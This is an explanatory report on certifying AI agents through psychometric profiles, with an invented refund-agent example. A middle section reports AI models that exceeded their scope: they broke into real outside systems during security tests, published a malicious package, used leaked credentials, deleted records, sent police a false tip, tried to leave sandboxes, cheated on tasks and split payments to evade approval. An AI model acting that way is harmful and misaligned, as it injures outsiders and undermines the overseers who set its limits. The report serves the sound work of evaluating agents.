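# Certifying AI agents by psychometric profile, and who is responsible for the evaluation

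## What it means to certify an AI agent by its profile

Psychometrics is the science of measuring qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, conscientiousness or anxiety. Employers, schools and clinics have long used its tests on people. In the early 2020s researchers began to apply the same methods to artificial intelligence, and some now propose using them to certify AI systems. They would measure how a system tends to behave, record the results as a profile, and use the profile to decide whether the system may do a particular job. A certificate would then give customers, insurers and regulators something to rely on. No established scheme certifies AI systems this way. Some of the tests exist and have published results, but much of the rest has been designed and not built.

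AI agents take actions through software tools and usually have a large language model at their core. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from chatbots because an agent's file writes, code changes and calls to outside services can alter things in the world. Companies already use agents widely. One of the paper's examples is the payments firm Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans.

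This discussion uses one example throughout, and everything in it is invented, including the figures. An online shop runs an agent that reads customers' messages, checks their orders and may pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. The problem is real, though. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, asked its members to imagine launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, and to work out which evaluations they would want to see first.

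The shop needs to know about its own deployment, meaning the agent as the shop has set it up, with a particular model version, instructions, tools, permissions, environment and responsible owner. For example, the same model could not lose the shop money if it had read-only access to the order database.

### What a success rate leaves out

Developers mostly test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the share each agent completes. If the refund agent handles 80% of its test cases correctly, the shop still cannot tell whether it fails on the same cases every time or on different ones.

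Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p* for that task, and compute (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks is the agent's consistency. Suppose two agents both score 80%. One completes the same eight tasks out of ten on every attempt and never completes the other two, so its consistency is 1, and the shop can send those two kinds of case to a member of staff. The other completes every task on four attempts out of five, so its consistency is 0.36, and the shop has no particular kind of case to send to staff.

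Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks, one requiring web research and work with files and the other simulating a customer service desk. Each task ran five times under identical conditions, then again with reworded instructions and with faults in the tools. Consistency was modest for all the models. Most handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. On the research tasks, recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. On the customer service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Serious violations were rare, but the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

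*New Paper*, a shorter account of the same project by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, takes up the objection that how an agent fails doesn't matter once it is accurate enough. It replies that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for that to be true. A shop paying small refunds could accept lower accuracy, but its customers do not send messages at random. Once one of them finds a wording that produces an undeserved refund, others will copy it, and an agent that handles 99% of ordinary messages correctly may pay out every time it receives that one.

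That study does not cover deliberate attacks or most of what happens when a customer keeps pushing. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means giving way to a user at the expense of what is true or right. Brennan and Cheong (2026) point out in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* that sycophancy is a shift in behaviour, so a tester needs a calm version of each scenario to measure the shift against. A benchmark with only polite customers making honest claims would not detect sycophancy.

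Susceptibility to temptation is even harder to see in a success rate, because an agent that cheats may appear to have finished the job. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. For four models released within a week of one another in November 2026, the figures were 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol), 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) and 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen). These figures are specific to Gray Swan's scenarios, and a refund agent built on any of the four models could cheat more or less often. Still, such a wide spread among new models from two leading developers is a good reason to measure cheating separately from success.

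### What psychometrics offers

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem. A firm hiring a bookkeeper, for example, may want someone conscientious. Conscientiousness is a *construct*, an abstract quality that helps explain and predict a person's behavior. To measure it, the firm gives applicants a test made up of *items*, which are single questions or tasks with scorable responses. One item might ask how far the applicant agrees with "I check my figures twice before I send them."

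The firm should not trust the total until it knows a few things about the test. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. A test that puts the same applicant in the top tenth on Monday and the bottom half on Friday has very little. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of conscientiousness at all, and that evidence comes in several kinds:

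- Content validity is about coverage. Thirty items on tidy desks would leave out punctuality and care with numbers.
- Criterion validity is about results outside the test, for instance whether high scorers make fewer errors in the accounts a year later.
- Construct validity is about fit with the theory of the trait. Scores should rise and fall with former employers' ratings of the same person's diligence, and should not merely track the size of an applicant's vocabulary.

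A test has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same construct in the same way in different groups. If an item sounds boastful in its Polish translation, Polish speakers will tend to rate themselves lower on it, and the firm will rank them below equally conscientious English speakers.

In the shop, the construct might be resistance to pressure from users, and an item might be a scripted customer who wants a refund that the policy rules out and threatens a bad review. Evidence of criterion validity would have to come from the shop's records of wrongful refunds. Invariance would have to be checked across models and languages, since a threat that sways one developer's model may have no effect on another's for reasons unrelated to the construct.

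Engineers use "agent reliability" to mean that the agent performs dependably, whereas in psychometrics reliability is a property of the measurement. The two are connected because an erratic agent will produce unstable scores on a short test, so the tester needs many more runs to get an informative result.

Psychometric tests and benchmarks both consist of items and scores, but *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), distinguishes them mainly by purpose. A psychometrician defines a construct and then has to show that the items measure it. Benchmark builders usually collect many relevant tasks and average the results to rank models, and validity is not their main concern. Psychometric tests take more work per item. They also normally rely on statistical models that need many test-takers, which is a problem when there may be only a few dozen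 AI models worth testing.

### From intelligence tests to deployment decisions

For decades AI researchers treated psychological tests as something for a machine to pass. Ye and colleagues trace the idea to a program that Evans wrote in 1964 to solve parts of intelligence tests. In 2003 Bringsjord and Schimanski gave the name "psychometric AI" to building systems that would excel at every established test of mental ability, including creativity.

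The purpose of the exercise changed with large language models, which could answer a personality questionnaire in fluent sentences. From about 2022, researchers gave them inventories written for people in order to describe the models themselves. Pellert and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Psychometrics* that models learn from texts carrying the values, beliefs and biases of countless human authors, and so acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", that may affect what they later produce. But Ye and colleagues list studies in which one model showed different traits depending on the topic or its instructions, and Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models' reports about themselves predict their behaviour only under some conditions.

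By 2026 the proposals had turned to decisions about real use. In *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin of the company Evolutionairy AI suggest a profile called the Machine Mindprint and a procedure for using it to decide where an agent may work. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which mental capabilities their work calls for, so that an organisation could compare the two. Brennan and Cheong check whether an agent keeps to its intended character across different kinds of conversation, though their results are preliminary.

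A tester can measure an agent's dispositions without assuming that it has a mind. A disposition here is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions. The tester infers it from repeated observation, as an engineer infers that a brake weakens when hot. Ye and colleagues use "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about a psychological state behind them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin deliberately leave the question of machine consciousness open.

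This caution makes it harder to justify predictions from a profile. Psychometricians generally suppose that a trait causes the answers on a test, so a score can predict conduct in situations the test didn't cover. If the construct is only a pattern in past responses, there is less reason to expect the pattern to continue in new situations. Ye and colleagues describe an unsettled dispute over whether the tests detect something stable in the models or only sophisticated mimicry. A certifier probably doesn't need to resolve that dispute. Mimicked restraint would protect the shop's money as well as any other kind if it held up with real customers, and only evidence about behaviour can show whether it does.

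### Benchmark, profile, certificate, licence

People often confuse these four, and a good result on the first can be mistaken for the last. A benchmark score is a single figure for performance on a fixed set of tasks, while a profile gives separate scores on several constructs, each with its uncertainty and the conditions of measurement. Prunty and colleagues explain the advantage of a profile with the example of a high jumper. Someone who knows that the athlete can clear two metres can predict what will happen at three, but knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts doesn't allow that prediction unless they also know how high the bar was.

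The profiles by Prunty and colleagues cover capabilities such as memory and reasoning, but the shop also needs to know how the agent tends to behave. An agent may be able to recognise a false claim and still pay it when the customer insists. MLCommons' scheme for rating agent products separately assesses whether an agent can do a task and whether it will stay within the tasks it is meant to do. A profile also doesn't settle whether to use the agent. Prunty and colleagues compare theirs to an aptitude assessment, which can help shortlist candidates but does not remove the need for a probationary period.

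A certificate adds the certifier's judgement that the evidence about a particular deployment meets a published standard for a particular job. Aviation works on this principle. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that aircraft systems have to meet set reliability targets before they enter service, and that capability alone is not enough. The vocabulary has not settled, however. Hsu and colleagues use the term "Agent Reliability Profile" for a testable claim that one deployment works within stated limits, with a named issuer, an accountable owner and a period of validity. That is closer to a certificate than to a psychometric profile, and it concerns operating limits in finance and does not attempt to measure traits.

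A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A certificate from a driving course may help someone get a licence, but it does not entitle them to drive. The shop might not need a licence to let software pay refunds, but it might still want a certificate because its insurer asks for one.

To certify the refund agent, someone first chooses a construct to measure, such as resistance to pressure. The evaluator, which runs the tests, writes scripted customers who press for refunds that the policy forbids, and runs 200 conversations between them and the agent. The agent pays in three of them, a rate of 1.5%, although with so few conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3% and 4.3%. The certifier decides that this result meets the standard and issues a certificate for this deployment and this job. Some months later,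 the agent pays $180 to a persuasive stranger, then to forty more. The shop, the model's developer, the evaluator or the certifier could be responsible for the loss, depending on what each had agreed to do.

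## What a profile has to record

The certifier in the shop example tested only resistance to pressure. A full profile would contain several constructs, and someone has to choose them. The longest worked-out list is the Machine Mindprint, which Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin proposed in May 2026. It has eight dimensions, which they regard as the minimum for agents that advise, negotiate or make transactions.

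### The eight dimensions of the Mindprint

The failures in the right-hand column are invented for the refund agent.

| Dimension | What it describes | A failure the shop could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right | It tells a customer that a parcel is "definitely lost" when the tracking record is blank |
| Source integrity | Whether it keeps apart what the user supplied, what it looked up, what it inferred and what it made up | It cites a clause that the refund policy does not contain |
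| Suggestibility resistance | Whether it keeps to a correct answer under pressure, flattery or a change of wording | It refuses a refund twice and pays after the third angry message |
| Context stability | Whether it keeps to earlier facts, limits and commitments, and describes its own abilities consistently | It promises to remember a complaint although it has no memory between conversations |
| Expressive alignment | Whether its tone suits the situation without misleading or manipulating anyone | It tells a bereaved customer that it knows how grief feels |
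| Tool integrity | Whether it picks the right tool, reports the result faithfully, and holds back when a tool fails or its permission is unclear | The payment system returns an error and the agent announces that the money is on its way |
| Drift monitoring | How far the other dimensions shift after updates or other changes | After a model update, it starts accepting screenshots as proof of purchase |
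| Distributional grounding | Whether the statistical pattern of its words looks like that of well-founded text | Its case summaries contain an odd spread of names and order numbers, some of them invented |

The last dimension relies on the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, which describes how a few words in ordinary text are very common and most are rare. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/(*r* + *q*)^*s*, where *r* is its rank by frequency and *q* and *s* are numbers fitted to the text. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest that fabricated text departs measurably from this curve, citing an earlier paper of their own. A sixty-word refund message would give an evaluator very little data for fitting the curve.

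How much each dimension matters depends on the job. A medical assistant needs good calibration above all, because a confident wrong answer can hurt a patient, while a companion chatbot needs expressive alignment. The same agent might be acceptable for brainstorming but not for unsupervised medical triage. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin therefore weight the dimensions differently in seven domains, including healthcare, law, finance and autonomous workflows. They say the weights should follow from the consequences of failure but offer no formula for setting them.

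Each profile comes with a "Validity Passport", which records the conditions under which the scores are valid. It covers the tested set-up (model version, tools, memory, instructions, sampling settings and domain) and the evidence (test version, scores with confidence intervals, and known limits). It also states which population and period the scores apply to, and when they expire. If the shop connected its refund agent to a new payment tool, the passport would no longer match the deployment.

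The profile then informs one of four decisions: approve, supervise, restrict or decline. For the refund agent, approval could mean paying refunds of up to $200 on its own. Supervision might mean that a member of staff confirms each payment, and restriction might mean that the agent only drafts replies. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin do not set score thresholds for these decisions.

They also report no measured profiles, so their work doesn't yet show whether the eight scores would come out the same on a second test or predict an agent's conduct on the job. Their company, Evolutionairy AI, could gain if buyers began asking for such profiles. The list may still be right, but so far its only support is argument and other people's studies of single dimensions.

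### Are all eight dispositions?

Drift monitoring looks out of place because monitoring is something the shop or its evaluator does, by running the same tests after each update and comparing the results. In their glossary, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin define the dimension as the direction, rate and size of change in the other scores. That is a quantity, but calculating it takes more than one round of testing, so a new agent would have no score. Drift seems to fit better in the Validity Passport, where they already list "drift status".

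Distributional grounding is probably a measuring technique. It is meant to detect invented material, the fault that source integrity describes, and Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say that evaluators can add it to the tests for source integrity.

That leaves six dispositions, and some of them overlap. Suggestibility resistance covers both giving in to an angry customer and changing an answer because the evidence came in a different order. The glossary's definition of context stability includes consistency under paraphrase. An agent that refuses a claim and then pays the same claim when it is worded more politely could lose marks on both, and the shop would count one weakness twice. Nobody has run a factor analysis on the Mindprint, which is how psychometricians usually settle such questions. They give many items to many test-takers and look at which scores rise and fall together.

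### Would a Mindprint have given warning?

Several real failures in 2026 are a rough test of the list. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine, an exercise known as capture the flag. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not define which systems were fair targets.

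Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. In another incident, an internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised the system was real.

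Better calibration alone would probably not have kept Mythos 5 from attacking, although the model was confident and wrong about where it was. Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

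Tool integrity comes closer, since it includes holding back when permission or scope is unclear. It fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, because that model went ahead with the attack much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it. So two models that committed similar acts had different weaknesses and would need different treatment. Clear written limits might be enough for an agent like Opus 4.7, whereas an agent like Mythos 5 might need a technical barrier.

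None of the eight dimensions describes a willingness to harm outsiders to finish a task. Anthropic calls this recklessness and names it as one of two faults behind the incidents. The other is biased reasoning, a habit of interpreting evidence to justify continuing. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin come close to covering both when they ask for goal stability and thresholds for referring decisions to a human in autonomous workflows, but they make neither a dimension.

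A profile also needs to record the situations in which the evaluator looked for each fault, because a good score may only mean that the hard situation never came up. Adding a ninth dimension called recklessness would not have been enough. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, but its testing before release did not reveal anything this severe. That testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

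A smaller case involved no hacking. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed several unwanted acts, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and reports that on 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model's job was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the webpage contained no description. The police said the tip had gone to spam and no investigator had received it.

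The invented sighting is a failure of source integrity, and sending it is arguably a failure of tool integrity. But a typical source-integrity test would check whether an agent attributes claims to the right documents, and Haiku 4.5 might well have passed. To catch this behaviour, an evaluator would have to set a task that seems to call for filling in a form that reaches strangers, when the agent has nothing true to write in it. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody had told the model not to submit a form. A list of prohibitions will always have gaps, so the profile should include how an agent behaves when no prohibition applies.

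### Being able to and tending to

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what a person can do when trying hard, from typical performance, what the person usually does. Ability tests aim to measure the first and personality tests the second. Mythos 5 gives a clear example of the difference. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the task history. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but did so less reliably when that would have meant giving up.

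An evaluator therefore has to set up the two kinds of test differently. To test whether the refund agent can spot a forged receipt, the evaluator should tell it to look for forgeries. To test whether it usually does, the evaluator should give it something that resembles an ordinary afternoon's work, with a forgery partway through and a customer waiting. The shop needs both results because the remedies differ. A better tool for checking receipts could help an agent that lacks the ability, but it would do little for one that notices the forgery and pays the refund anyway.

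High ability can also make a bad disposition more harmful. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI and tried to pay for a phone number to get one. When that failed, it found a free, disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. A less capable model with the same tendency would have got stuck when it couldn't get the phone number, so a certifier should be wary of letting a high ability score offset a low restraint score.

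### What an average hides

The incidents were rare as a share of test runs. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. If the refund agent did something equally serious at that rate, an evaluator who ran 200 conversations would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it.

The rate is much higher under some conditions. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into someone else's system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a separate exercise in which it deliberately gave the same model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended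 scope in 9 of those 43 runs, about 21%, in ways that affected real people and organisations. An average over 141,006 runs mostly reflects runs in which the model had no reason to attack anyone.

The 82% comes from a simulated exercise that an automated system was adjusting to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in practice, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. In every harmful run, the model also correctly expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. A profile could still legitimately report both figures if it included the conditions for each.

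An average of mild misbehaviour may also rank models in the wrong order. Anthropic used a language model to flag training episodes in which a model recognised a rule and argued its way around it. Late in training, it flagged 2.0% of episodes for Mythos 5 and 2.7% for the newer Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5 looked slightly better on this measure, but in the simulated exercise it did severe harm in 82% of runs, against 31% for Opus 5. The first comparison is rough because the two models trained on different mixtures of tasks, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild and severe forms are related. The shop should be just as careful about assuming that an agent that rarely makes small errors of judgement will rarely make a large one.

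Even severe acts may not form a single dimension. Anthropic ran the same eight models on coding jobs that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they work. These are some of the results:

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
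| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Sonnet 4.6 was among the milder models in one test and the worst in the other, while Mythos 5.1 showed the opposite pattern. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two tests is zero. Eight models are far too few to be conclusive, and Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models. Still, these results don't support combining the tests into one recklessness score.

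Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, but the overall scores were too coarse to show this effect.

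### Starting from the job

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin begin with general qualities and then weight them for each kind of work. Personnel psychologists usually begin with the work itself, carrying out a job analysis before they choose a test. An analyst watches people do the work, interviews them and their supervisors, and lists the tasks. Experienced workers rate how often each task comes up and how much damage a mistake would do. The analyst then works out what knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics the important tasks require, and only these become constructs to measure.

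Ordinary observation will miss rare events, so analysts also ask for accounts of critical incidents, which are occasions when someone did the job very well or very badly. They then sort the accounts by the behaviour that led to the good or bad result. The psychologist John Flanagan described this technique in 1954, having developed it from work on aircrew in the Second World War.

The shop could do the same. Its analyst would read several months of refund conversations and talk to the staff who handled refunds before the agent arrived. The result might look like this:

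| Part of the job | A critical incident | Construct |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the policy allows a refund | Counts the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery | Understanding of the policy (ability) |
| Answer a customer who disputes a refusal | Pays after a third threat of a bad review | Resistance to pressure (disposition) |
| Stay within the $200 limit | Pays a $350 claim in two parts of $175 | Respect for limits (disposition) |
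| Pass on cases it cannot settle | Makes up a reason to close the case | Willingness to hand over (disposition) |
| Tell the customer what has happened | Reports a payment that failed | Honest reporting (disposition) |
| Treat similar claims alike | Pays a claim in fluent English and refuses the same claim in broken English | Even-handedness (disposition) |
| Protect other customers' data | Reveals the address on someone else's order | Confidentiality (disposition) |

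Resistance to pressure falls under the Mindprint's suggestibility resistance, and honest reporting falls under its tool integrity. The Mindprint has no clear place for even-handedness or confidentiality, and there is little reason to measure distributional grounding for this job. Some models do use the kind of reasoning behind the split payment. Anthropic sorted the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training and found that in 12.7% of them, the model treated a shortcut as acceptable because it fell within the letter of the rules. In another 18.6%, the model made up an excuse for giving up.

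Job analysis can miss the ways agents fail, because the staff can only describe how people fail. A clerk told to try out some webpages would be very unlikely to send the police a false witness statement, so interviewing clerks would not have produced that item. The analyst would have to add incidents involving agents, including agents in other jobs. Constructs made for one shop also make agents harder to compare, so a buyer choosing between two may prefer the Mindprint's common vocabulary. The shop could reasonably use the Mindprint to check for things it has overlooked, but decide what goes into the profile, and how finely to divide it, based on the job.

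### What existing benchmarks cover

The shop would have much less work to do if published benchmarks already measured these constructs. The Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act has a related list of capabilities and propensities (roughly, dispositions) that developers of the most powerful models should assess. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify 194,955 benchmark questions against this list, after comparing its judgements with those of human experts on a sample of 597.

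On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to present false information as fact (hallucination), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested the ability to evade human oversight, self-replicate or carry out AI research autonomously.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites this as a finding about "the entire public benchmark corpus", which is too broad. Prandi and colleagues studied six question-and-answer benchmarks, and more than half of the questions came from one of them, the general-knowledge test MMLU. They left out coding benchmarks, and none of the six gives a model tools to use. Questions and answers could hardly reveal whether an agent evades oversight, so the zero is unsurprising. It also doesn't apply to the tests available at the end of 2026, which include Anthropic's sandbox exercise and Gray Swan's scenarios for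 cheating.

The finding does matter for anyone who wants to build a profile from the scores that developers publish most often. Prandi and colleagues chose five of the six benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. A refund agent can evade oversight in small ways, for instance by splitting a payment so that no manager has to approve it. A model's MMLU score doesn't help predict whether it would do this, so the shop or its evaluator would have to write a test for it.

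## Questionnaires that ask the agent about itself

The cheapest way to test the refund agent would be to ask it how it behaves. An item might read "I keep to the refund policy even when a customer is angry", with answers from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Running three hundred such items costs very little, and nobody has to build a mock shop or play the customer. Psychologists call the answers self-reports. Much of the early work in AI psychometrics relied on self-reports, usually collected with personality inventories written for people.

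### How a model takes a personality test

Most of these inventories measure the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has its own set of short statements. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, so that item is *forward-keyed*. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers the score, so that item is *reverse-keyed*. The scorer flips the answers to reverse-keyed items before averaging, so a 4 on a five-point scale becomes a 2.

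Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, worked out a procedure for giving such a test to a model:

1. They take one item, such as "I value cooperation over competition".
2. They put a short biography in front of it and tell the model to answer in a way that matches. One of these people loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter.
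3. They add an instruction to rate the statement, and a scale that runs from 1 to 5 or from A to E.
4. They look up how probable the model considers each option as the next piece of text, and count the most probable one as its answer.
5. They start afresh with the next item, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

Combining 50 biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five versions of the scale produces 1,250 simulated test-takers. Each one answers 419 items from two Big Five inventories and 11 shorter tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity, for a total of 523,750 answers per model.

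Other researchers leave out the biographies, let the model write its answer, or paste in a whole questionnaire at once. Of these differences, the biography matters most for certification, because a model given one describes that character rather than itself. An evaluator testing the shop's agent would have to keep the shop's own instructions and add no character.

### The case for the questionnaires

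Serapio-García and colleagues put 18 models through the checks that psychologists apply to tests for people. They began with reliability, in the sense of whether the items on one scale agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = *k r̄* / [1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*]

Here *k* is the number of items and *r̄* is the average correlation between pairs of them. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls as the other rises. With 60 items, an average correlation of only 0.2 gives an alpha of 0.94. Flan-PaLM 62B, a mid-sized Google model, had reliability figures that averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The same model without training to follow instructions had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, which are too low to be useful.

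Validity followed the same pattern. Scores on the two Big Five inventories had an average correlation of 0.90 in the best models, GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, and about zero in Llama 2 models without instruction training. The better models also reproduced links found in research on people, such as the one between higher agreeableness and lower aggression.

Prompts could also set the traits. Serapio-García and colleagues described a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "irresponsible" and qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", which gave nine levels for each trait. In 11 of the 12 models, the questionnaire scores followed the levels closely. They then had four models write social media posts under the same prompts and scored the posts with software that estimates personality from text. The correlation between questionnaire scores and post scores was 0.67, compared with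 0.38 in earlier research on people.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. In a statement from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that the method can test how well an AI evaluation predicts real-world behaviour, and that there is no point in setting rules if "you don't know what you're measuring". That is a good reason to check any test before a certifier uses it.

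The 0.67 correlation is weaker support for certification than it looks, though. Each character's questionnaire answers and posts came from the same prompt, such as a description of an extremely talkative person, so the two would agree if the model simply followed the prompt well both times. The shop's agent has one fixed set of instructions, and a correlation across thousands of invented characters doesn't show how the agent will behave under that set.

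A later study, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 psychological inventories in Russian to 22 newer models, without assigning them characters in its main experiment. It repeated each inventory at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Scores on the main personality inventories hardly changed between runs, whereas scores for anxiety and depression varied more, as they do in people.

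Two details make the stability harder to interpret. One inventory includes a lie scale, meant to catch people who present themselves too favorably, and 18 of the 22 models had raised scores on it. When Fedorinina and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, OpenAI's o4-mini replied that it had no real self on which to base preferences and was not allowed to lie, so it had settled on always answering "1". A model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answers, but any model that did always answer "1" would get perfectly stable but meaningless scores.

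In a side study, 15 people filled in the inventories and had the chatbot they normally use do the same. Each person's profile correlated with their chatbot's at between 0.44 and 0.88. Some of this correlation would probably appear between any person and any chatbot, since most profiles have the same high and low points. But if chatbots with a memory drift toward their users, a profile taken from a fresh copy may not fit a copy that has been in use for months. Fedorinina and colleagues did not compare the profiles with behaviour, which they name as a limitation.

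### Traits and answering habits

Always answering "1" is an extreme case of *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. A milder and very common form is agreeing with everything. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

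Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the bias with a simple model of how an answer comes about:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + error

Here *x* is the answer, *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), *θ* is the trait, and *b* is the response bias. The key *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. (This *k* is not the number of items in Cronbach's alpha.) Reversing an item therefore reverses the effect of the trait but not the effect of the bias.

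Suppose the trait is resistance to pressure and the error is zero. Agent A has average resistance, with *θ* = 3, but tends to agree with whatever it reads, with *b* = +1. On a forward-keyed item such as "I keep to the policy when a customer gets angry", it answers 3 + (3 − 3) + 1 = 4. On a reverse-keyed item such as "I make exceptions for customers who insist", it also answers 3 − (3 − 3) + 1 = 4. Agent B is more resistant than average, with *θ* = 4, and has no bias.

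| | Forward-keyed answer | Reverse-keyed answer | Score on an all-forward test | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (*θ* = 3, *b* = +1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent B (*θ* = 4, *b* = 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Both agents score 4 on a test with only forward-keyed items, so the shop cannot tell them apart. On a balanced test, the scorer flips A's second answer from 4 to 2, and the average of 4 and 2 is 3, A's true level. If *F* and *R* are an agent's average raw answers to the two kinds of item, the estimated trait is *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and the estimated bias is (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

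The same reasoning shows why members of a large group answer differently. If they differ mainly in the trait, those who give high answers to forward-keyed items will give low answers to reverse-keyed ones, so the correlation *ρ* between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, *ρ* will be positive. The share of the differences due to bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item Big Five inventory. For neuroticism, *ρ* was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 models, so the share due to bias was 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five traits, that share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

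Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.55–0.74, which by the same formula still attributes about 78–87% of the differences to bias. More importantly, 46 of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary ones, which include Claude and GPT-5.4 models, were less biased. They were typically no more biased than a person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased as a person on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but the headline figure may well overstate the problem for the kind of model a shop would rent.

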